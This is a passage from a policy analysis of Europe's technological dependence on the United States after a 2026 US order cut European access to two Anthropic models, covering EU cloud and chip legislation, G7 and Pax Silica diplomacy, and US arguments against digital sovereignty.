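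Europe's reliance on American suppliers is therefore well above 10%, but none of these sources shows that it is 80% in every area. In the index's platforms and devices category, the five European countries that Mayer and Lu examined more closely scored between 0.83 and 0.89 for dependence on American companies. The popular 80% figure is about right for browsers, search engines and phone software, but it does not measure AI, and the data are seven years old. The Bonn team has since extended the index to 51 countries, and CASSIS's *Digital Dependence Index 2.0* gave autumn 2026 as the date for publishing it online.

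### How fast suppliers can withdraw and users can switch

Even an accurate market share would not measure how vulnerable Europe is, because vulnerability also depends on how quickly a product can be replaced and what stops working without it. A company that buys all its translation software from one American supplier, but has a European program installed and ready, would lose only an afternoon if the supplier withdrew. Another company might buy only a tenth of its software from America, but its production would stop if that tenth included the system that runs its factories.

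The damage from a cutoff depends mostly on timing. A customer is without service for roughly as long as it takes to switch, minus the notice it had. A customer that needs three months to switch and gets two weeks' notice is without service for about eleven weeks.

The political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, whose terms Mayer and Lu borrowed, similarly distinguished "sensitivity", the cost of a disruption before people have adjusted to it, from "vulnerability", the cost that remains after they have adjusted. Trade economists already apply the idea to goods. The European Commission has listed products on which the EU depends heavily, at first 137 and later 204. In *Geopolitics of EU Economic Security*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, Ulgen scored the vulnerability of imports and the difficulty of replacing them separately. Online services should be assessed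 the same way, but with more weight on how quickly they can be withdrawn, because a company can stockpile metals or medicines but not cloud access.

The table ranks the five layers on both counts. The times are rough estimates from how each technology works.

| Layer | Speed of withdrawal (1 = fastest) | Difficulty of switching (1 = hardest) |
|---|---|---|
| AI models used online | 1: hours, as in June | 5: minutes to weeks |
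| Cloud services | 2: hours | 4: months |
| Business software | 3: hours if online, longer for installed copies | 3: months to years |
| Computing capacity | 4: depends on who owns the machines | 2: years to build |
| Chips | 5: chips already installed keep working | 1: many years |

The two rankings are in opposite order. If the United States stopped selling AI chips to Europe, the processors already in European data centres would keep working, and a shortage would develop over months and years as demand grew. Europe could not quickly replace the American supply, but it would have some time to respond. Computing capacity is similar, because many data-centre owners rent only space and power to customers who bring their own machines. Where an American company owns the machines, it can switch them off as quickly as it could a cloud service.

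Cloud services and business software carry the most risk, because a supplier can withdraw them within hours and a large customer may need months or years to leave. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, told a conference in 2026 that the EU "runs on Microsoft" and that "the US could turn us off inside one hour". Her estimate is a guess, and switching off a whole continent would be harder than switching off two models. But Anthropic switched off its two models in less than five hours in June, without having planned for the order.

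Replacing US technology can be slow. The French government announced that its domestic intelligence service, the DGSI, would replace the data-analysis tools of the American company Palantir with those of a French company, ChapsVision. According to press reports cited by The Innovator, the change would probably take several years because the DGSI had renewed its long-term contract with Palantir in 2025. The contract therefore seems to be holding the agency back at least as much as the technology. Most organisations would lack the DGSI's strong motive, chosen replacement and public support from the prime minister.

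Online AI models are the easiest of the five to replace. The error message Willison received on 12 June named another model he could use. A chat user can pick another model from a menu. A company that has built automated agents around one model needs longer, because instructions and tests written for that model may work less well with the next one, and the company has to check the results again. As firms give more of their work to agents, AI models will probably move up the right-hand column. In June, though, the US government cut off the kind of technology users could replace most quickly, so the disruption is a poor guide to what an order against cloud services would do.

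None of this shows how likely such an order is. The think tank CERRE argued in *Can the EU reconcile digital sovereignty and economic competitiveness* (2025) that disruptions of this kind may be very unlikely but would be so damaging that the EU cannot ignore them. It also doubted that Europe could offer competitive products at every layer. American products have a high market share partly because European firms find them useful. The Centre for European Reform (2026) wrote that economists often blame Europe's slow growth on businesses adopting new technology too late, so pushing firms off American products could make them less competitive.

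### What European companies lost in June

Marchandon's report, published ten days into the cutoff, quoted or described about ten European companies but named none that had lost a service it was using. This is probably mainly because Fable 5 had been public for only three days before the cutoff, so most of its European users were still trying it out. Any European partners using Mythos 5 would have lost more.

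Because the launch was short, the lack of reported damage from the June cutoff does not show that Europe could cope with losing American AI, and the cutoff cannot be used as an example of the economic harm a kill switch would do.

Executives from Siemens, Renault, Orange and ChapsVision told Reuters that their companies already used a mixture of American, Chinese and European models to avoid depending on one provider. They spoke at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, the week before the report appeared. Siemens uses DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, both Chinese, alongside Nemotron and other American and European models. Renault works with Google, Microsoft, Mistral, DeepSeek and the software company Dataiku, though it said it was not yet using DeepSeek "in a meaningful way". ChapsVision uses Mistral, Anthropic, OpenAI and Qwen.

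According to Marchandon, the American restrictions were pushing European companies to spread their risk faster. But the companies mostly described arrangements that must have existed before 12 June, since a firm of Siemens's size does not adopt several families of models in a week. Cost was another motive. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and agents use many tokens. Orange said its executives would be "obsessed with cost per token" by the end of the year, and Renault said rising token costs were forcing it to adapt. A company that wants cheaper models for simple tasks will end up with several suppliers regardless of US policy.

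The companies also disagreed about what sovereignty should mean. Cedrik Neike, who runs Siemens's digital industries business, said that people often confuse sovereignty with autarky (economic self-sufficiency), which he called "absolutely not the way to do it". SAP and the French IT company Sopra Steria likewise wanted diversification, not isolation. ChapsVision took sovereignty to mean having a credible alternative ready if a supplier cut off a key service. All of these views fit the narrow sense of AI sovereignty.

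Orange went further, saying the restrictions had made "patently clear" how much Europe needs an AI service that it controls and that nobody will switch off "on a whim". The telecoms company says it can run any open-source model, including Chinese ones, on its own data infrastructure. It compared this to buying a painting in China and bringing it home. The comparison works for access, but it does not settle whether a Chinese model is safe to use. Orange and OVHcloud would both gain if European customers moved to European infrastructure, and ChapsVision sells itself as a substitute for Palantir. Siemens and Renault are mainly buyers, so their evidence is more useful on this point, and neither described the cutoff as an emergency.

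Using several models protects a company only if they fail separately. In June it would have worked well, since the order covered two models from one developer. It would also help against an order covering every American AI company, if one of the alternatives was European or Chinese and the company had tested it. It would not help a company that used four different models through a single American cloud. None of the four companies told Reuters which clouds their models run on. Capgemini, a French IT consultancy, said most AI providers were trying to ease European concerns by offering alternatives to remote access, but that this was still in progress.

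### What firms have told pollsters since

Proton surveyed 1,500 business people in France, Germany and the UK between 15 and 24 July, about two weeks after Fable 5 came back. The DropTimes' *Proton Survey Finds 74% Concerned About Losing US Tech Access* reported that each country had 500 respondents, all involved in decisions about technology, backup, security or continuity. Nearly three-quarters were at least somewhat concerned about a US cloud "kill switch", and one in twenty were not concerned at all, according to ITPro's *US cloud 'kill switch' is as dangerous as ransomware, European businesses fear*. Concern was roughly as high as for ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment.

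A third of the sample was British and so outside the EU. Proton also seems not to have asked the same questions before June, and without an earlier figure, the 74% is not evidence that the cutoff made European firms more worried. "At least somewhat concerned" is a low threshold, particularly for people whose job is to plan for failures.

TechRadar's *75 percent of European businesses fear a US tech kill switch* reports that fewer than half of the firms surveyed had a written and tested continuity plan. About 55% said they could not last more than a day. It-daily's *Cloud Dependency* explains that respondents were estimating how long they could operate before business came to a standstill if they lost access to cloud and online services. TechRadar described this as not surviving, which could be mistaken for bankruptcy. Losing those services would be a far larger loss than losing Anthropic's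 models in June. The respondents' main fears, each named by 36%, were that employees could not work productively and that the company could not serve its customers.

The firms had looked for European alternatives mainly in email and cloud file storage, neither of which the June order had affected. Proton sells both services, which may have influenced its questions. The result is still consistent with the ranking of the layers, because a supplier can cut off email and stored files in hours, while a large company needs months to move them.

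## European sovereignty plans before the cutoff

By the time of the US order on 12 June 2026, European officials had worried for well over a year that Washington might withhold technology from them. The European Commission had published its main proposals for reducing that risk on 3 June. The cutoff can therefore explain only European policies that were introduced or changed after it.

### Chips, email and Greenland

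In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department published a rule that divided EU countries into two groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Ten member states, including France, Germany and Ireland, could buy the chips almost freely. The other 17, including Poland, Greece and Costa's home country, Portugal, faced limits on how many they could buy. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, so it had little practical effect in Europe. The rule treated EU countries differently according to how far Washington trusted them, whereas the order of June 2026 did not. Reiners argues that the chip controls of both administrations increased European support for depending less on the United States.

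Also in May 2025, it emerged that Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, had lost his Microsoft email account. The US had sanctioned him in February because the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, and who disconnected the account is still disputed. Khan moved to Proton, the Swiss company that now surveys European firms about kill switches. Although the case involved one person, European politicians often cited it because it concerned office software that nearly every ministry uses.

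The third episode concerned trade rather than technology. In January 2026 President Trump threatened tariffs on eight European countries, six of them in the EU, for opposing his attempt to acquire Greenland, a Danish territory. He dropped the threat on 21 January, but it was an example of Washington using economic pressure against its allies, which some Europeans had thought far-fetched.

The European Parliament passed its resolution on technological sovereignty the next day. The industry committee had approved its report seven months earlier, so the text was not a response to Greenland. In the Parliament's *European technological sovereignty and digital infrastructure*, members asked the Commission for a law on developing cloud computing and AI, and wanted a network of AI gigafactories as part of a basic layer of public infrastructure.

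### The dispute over Mythos Preview

That spring the EU also had trouble getting access to an Anthropic model. On 7 April Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to a small group of mostly American technology companies, including Apple, Nvidia and Google. Organisations with early access could find and fix flaws in their systems before attackers found them. On 16 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026) quoted the company's regional head, Pip White, as promising British banks access "in the very near term".

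EU institutions had to wait for access to Anthropic's Mythos model. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access after learning that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in systthat European banks and governments rely on daily. Valdis Dombrovskis, the EU's economy commissioner, confirmed that Anthropic had briefed Commission officials on the model's abilities. Banking Exchange's *EU presses Anthropic for access to Mythos as cyber concerns grow* reported that the Commission also wanted a way for European banks and companies to test their own defences with the model.

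IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported that Anthropic had turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Meanwhile, OpenAI was offering the Commission access to one of its own models. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that once the Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, began in August, it would "ensure" that it received access to Mythos if needed.

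In late May, Commission officials planned to ask Anthropic in person in San Francisco for access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June that Anthropic had told the Commission that weekend that ENISA could join Project Glasswing. Anthropic was also expanding the programme to 150 more companies in 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements, according to ICT Business' *EU Pushes for Access to Anthropic’s Mythos*.

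The US order came less than two weeks after the offer to ENISA. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that the invitation had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). The order probably prolonged the delay but cannot have caused all of it, since ENISA did not have working access before 12 June either.

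This dispute suggests that Europe's interest in access to the most advanced models predated the cutoff. Finance ministers were already demanding access in the spring, when the obstacle appeared to be Anthropic's choice of customers. The cutoff then showed that the US government could overrule the company. Regnier's threat might have swayed a reluctant Anthropic, but a European law cannot make the Commerce Department issue a licence.

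### AI strategy and the first gigafactories

The Commission's AI strategy dates from 2025. At an AI summit in Paris that February, von der Leyen announced €20 billion for AI gigafactories, each with roughly 100,000 advanced AI chips. By June 2025 the Commission had received 76 expressions of interest in building one. The funding amounts changed after June 2026, but the programme was already 16 months old when the US government wrote to Anthropic.

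In April 2025 the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan, which covered computing infrastructure, data, skills, the development and adoption of AI, and simpler regulation. The Apply AI Strategy followed in October. It urged European organisations to consider AI first when they reorganise their work, and included some support for technological sovereignty. These plans mostly served AI sovereignty in the wide sense of building a European industry that could compete. A gigafactory full of Nvidia processors would give European developers more computing power, but it would not reduce their dependence on American chips.

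The EU had also begun to deal with dependence on cloud companies. Its Data Act makes it easier for customers to switch cloud providers. In November 2025 the Commission opened three investigations into the cloud market under its competition rules for large digital platforms, two of them to determine whether particular providers should face stricter obligations.

### The technological sovereignty package

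On 3 June 2026 the Commission presented its European Technological Sovereignty Package. It consists of two proposed laws, the Cloud and AI Development Act and the Chips Act 2.0, plus a strategy for open-source software and a plan for using digital technology and AI in the energy system. Von der Leyen said Europe could not "afford to depend on others" for the technologies that keep hospitals and energy grids running, according to the European Commission's *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026).

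The package came out nine days before the US order and six days before Anthropic launched Fable 5. It had been in preparation much longer. Draghi had recommended a cloud and AI law in his 2024 report, and the Commission collected 436 responses to a public consultation between April and July 2025. *Cloud and AI development act* (Marcelin, 2025) briefed members of the European Parliament on the coming proposal that December. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) says the Commission postponed the package several times, so it could easily have come out after the cutoff and looked like a response to it.

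The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) says that three non-European companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, and that the share of EU providers fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. It warns that foreign laws might force these companies to hand over European data. It also describes the kill switch risk that the cutoff made widely known: "unilateral decisions by third-country actors could disrupt service provision".

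#### Cloud rules

The proposed cloud act would rate cloud services on four "Union assurance levels", according to how well they are protected from foreign interference. Providers would assess themselves for level 1, and outside auditors would check levels 2 to 4. Every public body would have to buy cloud services that meet at least level 1. National governments would also assess which public activities matter for "public order", and the bodies responsible for those activities could buy only services at level 2, 3 or 4, depending on the risk.

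American companies could still win some public contracts under the act. A cloud service controlled from outside the EU could qualify for level 3 if the EU recognised its home country as offering sufficient assurances. The Commission describes no similar route to level 4. Private companies in critical sectors such as energy could voluntarily carry out the same kind of assessment.

It is less clear how the levels would apply to an online AI model like Fable 5. The memorandum describes them as criteria for cloud services, but Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services* quotes a promise that providers of cloud and AI services could use them. In any case, public buyers of AI systems would have to consider how much a bid contributes to the European economy and technology base. The Commission's article-by-article summary does not mention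 a reserve of models for users who suddenly lose access to one.

#### AI projects and data centres

The Commission could designate projects that develop the most advanced AI, particularly in cybersecurity, as "frontier AI priority projects". The EU would then give them computing time in proportion to what member states contributed, within the limits of its public supercomputers. The Commission also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. Governments would set aside zones where developers get permits faster and grid operators know in advance how much electricity the zones will need.

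The proposal comes with little new public money. It provides for 25 staff, 15 of whom the Commission would move from other work. The headline sums for the whole package are much larger. According to Open Future, they are €200 billion for data centres by 2036, €120 billion for chips, €100 billion for cloud services, AI and gigafactories combined, and €2 billion for open-source software. These are mostly targets for attracting investment, not budgeted spending. They total €422 billion, so much of the €500 billion that von der Leyen spoke of in Dublin may have been in the Commission's plans since 3 June.

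#### Chips

The Chips Act 2.0 would replace a 2023 law that was meant to help double Europe's share of world chip production to 20% by 2030, but the share is still below 10%. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) explains that the first law concentrated too much on building large factories and too little on chip design, packaging, materials and demand from European industry. The new law would support chip design and production, help create demand, and prepare for supply crises. It would also limit permit procedures to 12 months, according to Jones Day's *EU Proposes Tech Sovereignty Package with Major Implications for Digital Markets* (2026).

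### Objections and progress by December

*72 mentions of “sovereignty,” zero definitions* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported that American cloud companies were already criticising the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act on the day it appeared. As the title says, the proposal uses the word 72 times without defining it. Governments and companies can therefore support it for different reasons, but national authorities may have trouble deciding whether a particular service qualifies. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) found that several European organisations supported the proposal, and that the critics who called it discriminatory came mostly from outside the EU.

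Some Europeans think the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act is too weak. *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) argues that it is likely to "preserve the status quo". One objection is that if governments apply the public-order test narrowly, most public bodies will need only level 1, for which providers assess themselves. An American company that met the level 1 criteria could then keep most of its public customers. Others object to the economics. Their complaint, in Euronews' *EU's cloud and AI development act gets mixed reception* (2026), is that the EU could not triple its data-centre market without "intrusive market engineering".

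The European telecoms lobby Connect Europe (2026) supports the act but wants faster permits everywhere, not only in special zones, where it fears a few large companies would crowd out smaller ones. It is more worried about mandatory sovereignty requirements. Telecompaper's *Connect Europe urges caution over EU CADA plans to apply sovereignty requirements* reports that the group welcomed the general direction of the Parliament's draft report but warned against extending them to private operators of critical services. The Commission had made assessments voluntary for those companies in June.

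Such an extension would be a real change from the 3 June text, making it one of the few places where the cutoff could have affected the package. The cutoff would also be a reason for it, since a bank or power company can lose an American service just as a ministry can. But members of the Parliament often toughen Commission proposals anyway, so evidence from the negotiators would be needed to establish a link, such as an amendment citing the June order.

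Despite the cutoff and the Dublin meeting, neither proposal had become law by early December 2026. The Parliament and the national ministers in the Council of the EU still had to agree on both texts. The Parliament's industry committee was handling the chips proposal. On 2 December the European Committee of the Regions, the EU's assembly of regional and local politicians, called for simpler procedures and less paperwork in an opinion reported in its *Chips Act 2.0*.

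### Costa's priorities before June

Costa's invitation to the leaders' retreat of 12 February 2026 was mainly about the EU's single market. Costa wrote that companies in sectors such as digital technology, telecoms and energy were too small to invest and innovate enough to compete globally. He favoured cross-border mergers, simpler rules and, in some strategic areas, a preference for European suppliers. He also asked the leaders how to reduce dependencies "in areas like critical raw materials and technology", and warned that Europe's openness "should not be mistaken for weakness".

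The letter uses the phrase "strategic autonomy", an older EU term for much the same idea as sovereignty, but it does not use the word sovereignty or mention AI. When Costa spoke about AI at the UN Security Council in September 2025, he concentrated on regulation. He called for international rules as ambitious as the EU's AI Act, according to the Council of the EU's *International summits addressing artificial intelligence*.

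The leaders were already familiar with dependence on foreign technology. Their joint conclusions of October 2025 called for stronger European sovereignty in digital technology, and France and Germany held a summit on the subject in Berlin the following month. Costa raised technological dependence in February 2026, four months before the cutoff. The main change in his letters by November 2026 was the prominence of AI, though two texts are a small sample.

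### What was and was not policy on 11 June

The EU already had:

- a law that makes it easier to change cloud provider
- a gigafactory programme, with €20 billion announced for it
- a formal proposal for minimum sovereignty requirements when public bodies buy cloud services
- formal proposals to support advanced European AI projects, triple data-centre capacity and strengthen the chip industry
- an offer of Mythos access for its cybersecurity agency

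It did not yet have:

- any of the package's new rules in force
- a proposal from the Commission to make the cloud act's sovereignty levels compulsory for private companies
- a common fallback for users who lose an online AI model
- an American guarantee of continued access to advanced chips or models
- a publicly announced leaders' debate devoted to AI

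## What governments said and sought from June to October

The European Commission first commented on the US order on Sunday 14 June, two days after Lutnick's letter. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, accepted part of the American reasoning, saying that the newest AI models "raise serious cybersecurity concerns", but he said that measures taken in response "should not be discriminatory against partners". He also called the order "a further illustration of why Europe needs to strengthen its technological sovereignty", according to The News International's *EU commission reviews practical impact of Anthropic decision* (2026).

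Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technological sovereignty, answered the national security argument more directly the next day. She wrote that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" and would remain a trusted partner. Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after U.S. AI access cut* (2026) reported that she thought the episode "underlines the need for Europe's technological sovereignty". She urged the EU to quickly adopt measures to reduce its dependence on foreign technology.

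Regnier and Virkkunen wanted the US government to treat Europe as an ally and the EU to become less reliant on that ally. Their statements are poor evidence of why they wanted this. The Commission had published its technological sovereignty package 12 days before Virkkunen spoke, and it was her job to get the package passed. She would have urged quick adoption in any case, and the cutoff gave her a good example. Regnier's word "further" also implies that he already had other examples. A request that officials had not made before 12 June would be stronger evidence that the cutoff changed their aims.

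German reactions were similar. APA's *EU-Kommission kritisiert US-Sperre für KI-Modelle* (2026) quotes Ralf Wintergerst, president of the digital industry association Bitkom, as saying that Germany and Europe depended on the US government's goodwill for access to the strongest models. Bitkom wanted more support for European providers, though as an industry association it would probably have wanted that without the cutoff. Anselm Küsters, an AI expert at the Freiburg think tank Centrum für Europäische Politik, objected to the order itself. He argued, much as Anthropic did, that every AI model can in principle be jailbroken.

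### The G7 summit in Evian

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies that includes the United States, met in the French resort of Evian from 15 to 17 June. The EU also takes part, and von der Leyen and Costa attended.

Von der Leyen set out the EU's aims on the first day, with Costa beside her, but did not mention the cutoff ordered three days earlier. She said the EU wanted "our own AI future, not in isolation" but with trusted partners (von der Leyen, 2026, *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa*). She asked the G7 countries to share information and to have independent bodies evaluate new models before release. Earlier in the statement, she complained that Europe had again seen its energy dependency "being weaponised", referring to the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, but she did not extend the complaint to AI.

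One possible reason is that Europeans were about to ask the Americans for wider access to advanced models. Several delegations discussed this at dinner that evening, mainly with Lutnick, who had signed the order. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) cites three diplomatic sources who described a plan to let selected "trusted partners" use models from Anthropic and other American companies. One source said the partners could be countries or companies.

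Making France a trusted partner might have restored access for any French hospital or small firm, whereas approving companies one by one would probably have helped a few banks and telecoms operators first and left most European users cut off. Lutnick's letter of 26 June used a list of organisations, but all were American. Ten days after the first reports of the plan, the talks had not secured even company-by-company approval for Europeans. The plan lost its immediate purpose when Lutnick lifted the order for everyone on 30 June.

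On 17 June the leaders had lunch with the heads of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The G7 Research Group (2026), a University of Toronto team that tracks the summits, published a list of participants dated 13 June, the day after the order. The organisers must therefore have planned the lunch before the cutoff.

Von der Leyen told the lunch that Europeans and Americans "use each other's trusted technology", and that both sides would benefit if Europeans could use the best models safely. Payne and Brice of Reuters reported that she also praised American efforts to make AI companies release powerful models responsibly. She was probably referring to President Trump's executive order of 2 June, which asked companies to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of cybersecurity testing, rather than the order against Anthropic. According to the Greek news site To Manifesto,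 her three priorities for cooperation were voluntary controls of this kind, joint work on AI in fields such as health care and industry, and preparation for a time when machines do almost everything better than people. She also promoted the EU's gigafactories.

Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, concludes that the other G7 members want both technological sovereignty and cooperation with the United States. He believes they already wanted sovereignty and that the cutoff accelerated this. Part of his evidence is that AI executives from every G7 country, and one from India, attended the lunch. Given the date of the list, their presence is better evidence that the wish for sovereignty already existed than that the cutoff accelerated it.

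Press reports differ on what the G7 leaders agreed. iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes a joint statement asking finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how advanced AI affects financial stability, productivity and jobs. Newswav's *G7 leaders seek common ground on AI access and safeguards* reports that the leaders did not agree on a joint declaration. These may be different texts, since the commitments that iTnews and Bitter list concern studying and evaluating models, not access to them.

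President Emmanuel Macron of France, who hosted the summit, said several democracies would start building a platform for common AI standards in the coming months. He also expected progress on access to American models within weeks. Access returned two weeks after the summit, but through a deal between Lutnick and Anthropic. None of Lutnick's three known conditions concerned Europe.

The trusted-partner plan is the clearest new request of the summer. In the spring, European finance ministers had asked Anthropic for access to Mythos, but at Evian governments asked the US Commerce Secretary. The plan would not have helped European cloud companies or chipmakers, so when officials raised it, they were not using the cutoff to promote an industrial programme.

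### Pax Silica

The following week, while both models were still unavailable to Europeans, the EU joined Pax Silica, an American technology alliance. The US government had launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of AI chips, critical minerals and other advanced technology, and to limit China's progress. The UK, Japan, South Korea, India and Australia had already joined, as had Greece, Finland and Sweden, according to Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* (2026).

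Members of the alliance sign a declaration that is not legally binding. The US government wants to coordinate export controls and investment with them, and is particularly interested in Europe because of ASML, the Dutch company that dominates chipmaking machine production. France objected that the alliance was an attempt to colonise Europe and conflicted with the EU's pursuit of technological sovereignty. French officials also wanted to know whether it would limit the EU's freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands favoured joining, mainly so that the EU would present a united front to the Americans. The Commission wanted the EU to join as a bloc because several member states were already signing separately.

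The EU's decision to join largely predates the cutoff. Member states' ambassadors authorised the Commission to proceed in early June, according to Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026), which criticises the lack of any debate in the European Parliament. Euronews had expected the ambassadors to approve this on 3 June, the day the Commission presented its sovereignty package. According to Reiners, France dropped its objections after receiving informal guarantees that the EU would not have to copy American chip export controls, for example on ASML's machines.

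Regnier said in Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026) that a senior Commission official travelled to the United States on Tuesday 23 June to sign the Pax Silica declaration. He said the EU was joining to secure its supply of semiconductors. The European Commission went further in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), writing that such cooperation would "contribute to the EU's tech sovereignty".

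The Commission thus used the word "sovereignty" both for a law that would favour European cloud providers and for membership of an alliance led by Washington. It had prepared for both uses before June. An article on the website of WITA, an American trade association, quotes the Commission's planned wording for the package, that technological sovereignty "does not equate isolation, protectionism, or tech decoupling". What officials requested after the cutoff is therefore better evidence of their aims than their use of the word.

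The EU could have delayed its signature until European users had Fable 5 back, but it deepened its cooperation with the United States 11 days after the cutoff. Perhaps the Commission cared more about chips and minerals than about two AI models, or thought that withholding a non-binding signature would give it little leverage.

#### Viola's request

The official who signed was Roberto Viola, the Commission's most senior civil servant for digital policy. In Washington he mainly sought a guarantee that the EU would keep its access to advanced American chips and AI models, but he "returned to Brussels empty-handed", writes Reiners, relying on an article in *Foreign Policy*. The US government had informally assured France about what the EU would not have to do, but it would not give Viola even an informal promise about its own future conduct.

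The request was only partly new. European governments had worried about chips since the Biden administration's rule of January 2025, and the EU had agreed in its trade deal with the United States to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips. Viola partly wanted an assurance that Washington would let American companies deliver them. The part of his request about AI models looks much more like a response to the cutoff, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were still off when he arrived.

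India says it did better at the same summit. S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's technology ministry, said the US government had promised to maintain access to AI models once it had provided them, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP, a bulletin from a Mexican university. This account of the promise comes from the Indian side, and the promise would not oblige the Americans to provide a new model. But it would have covered what happened on 12 June, when users lost a model they already had. If both accounts are right, the US government was willing to reassure one ally and not another. Viola may have asked for a more formal or more extensive promise than India did.

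Other members wanted a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios (*Trump puts allies on notice*, 2026) that governments should design controls together with trusted partners instead of having "something that gets imposed". In the same article, Regnier said that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". That seems to rule out offering concessions such as changes to the AI Act in exchange for access.

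The alliance kept growing. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries after the June summit, plus the EU and Taiwan. It also lists the common criticisms that the alliance is unfocused, centred on the United States and missing important countries such as Canada. The day before the Dublin meeting, Euronews published *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

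### Helberg's case against digital sovereignty

Jacob Helberg, the US Under Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, designed Pax Silica. On 23 June, the day Viola travelled to sign the declaration, he published an essay against digital sovereignty. Decode39's *America’s new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies*, which gives the date, interprets the essay as a plan for organising Western technology around specialised allies.

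Helberg argues in *The Digital Sovereignty Trap* that a company that copies an existing product enters a crowded market where its profits shrink, whereas inventing a new one gives it the market to itself. He applies this to countries, arguing that if forty governments each pay for a national cloud and AI model, they will all build much the same thing, in markets too small to support even one of them. By the time they have copied last year's technology, the leading companies will have moved on.

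Helberg thinks countries should buy existing technology from allies and focus on inventing new technology, an approach he calls "innovation sovereignty". His main example is 5G mobile networks. The United States had no large manufacturer of 5G base stations, so it bought them from trusted allies and concentrated on the software and cloud services that run over the networks. He adds that a country's most valuable asset is what its own firms learn from using technology, because no rival can copy it.

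This is a serious argument against AI sovereignty in the wide sense, and some Europeans would agree with much of it. Cedrik Neike of Siemens, for example, also rejected self-sufficiency. The point about small markets applies more to a single country than to the EU, whose 27 members can share the cost of a model or data centre.

Helberg does not explain what a country should do if its trusted partner stops supplying it, which is the narrow problem the cutoff exposed. His 5G example avoids this problem because an installed base station does not need the manufacturer's permission for each call, whereas Fable 5's users had nothing installed. A company could accept nearly everything in the essay and still keep a second model ready.

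The essay is aimed at the United Nations, and Helberg mentions neither Europe nor the cutoff. It became part of the American response to Europe when the State Department referred Reuters reporters to it, after the White House passed on their question about the kill switch. The resulting story, which The Jerusalem Post published, mistakenly quoted Helberg as attacking "autarkist measures". In his sentence "measures" is a verb, because he is describing how an "autarkist" judges his own strength.

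The US government, like the EU, was fitting the cutoff into arguments it had been making since before June. Nextgov's *State official to EU* (2026) reported in April that Helberg had told the EU to work with the United States on technology policy or fall a generation behind. He used nearly the same phrase in the essay's subtitle. CP24's *US orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (2026) reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had signed a cable on 18 February ordering diplomats to lobby against foreign rules on how American companies handle personal data.

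Helberg came closest to defending the cutoff on 25 June at the Pax Silica summit, where he said Washington was taking a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing its most advanced models so that friends and partners would not come under attack. He did not answer The National's questions about Anthropic (*At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). The next day, Lutnick gave American organisations access first. Protecting allies from hackers is a poor reason for doing that, though it is a reason to restrict a dangerous model everywhere.

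### Rubio's instruction on the kill switch

On 16 July Rubio sent American diplomats worldwide talking points against the kill switch idea. He wrote, "There is no government 'magic button'", and called the story "exaggerated". He argued that neither "pausing narrow uses" nor requiring 30 days of testing before a powerful technology's release amounted to a kill switch. According to Reuters, he did not name Anthropic or refer specifically to the June order.

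Rubio was right that the government has no device for turning off American technology, since it had to order Anthropic to do so, but the result was the same for a customer in Frankfurt. His two examples, a restriction on a narrow use and a delay before release, do not describe what happened in June. The order covered every use of both models by foreigners, and Fable 5 had already been on sale for three days.

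Rubio also told diplomats to promote American AI as the best available and to describe building rival systems from scratch as a waste of time and money. He wrote that American companies could build large, independent AI infrastructure abroad, and said of it, "It's yours." This could be true of a data centre that a foreign government owns and uses to run open-weight models, but not of an online model like Fable 5.

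Two members of the European Parliament rejected his argument. Christophe Grudler said the episode showed that the United States had a real kill switch over essential technologies and was "more than willing to use it". Aura Salla said Europe could not keep relying on access that a foreign government could switch off overnight. She blamed the mistrust not only on the cutoff but also on Trump's repeated threats against countries such as Denmark.

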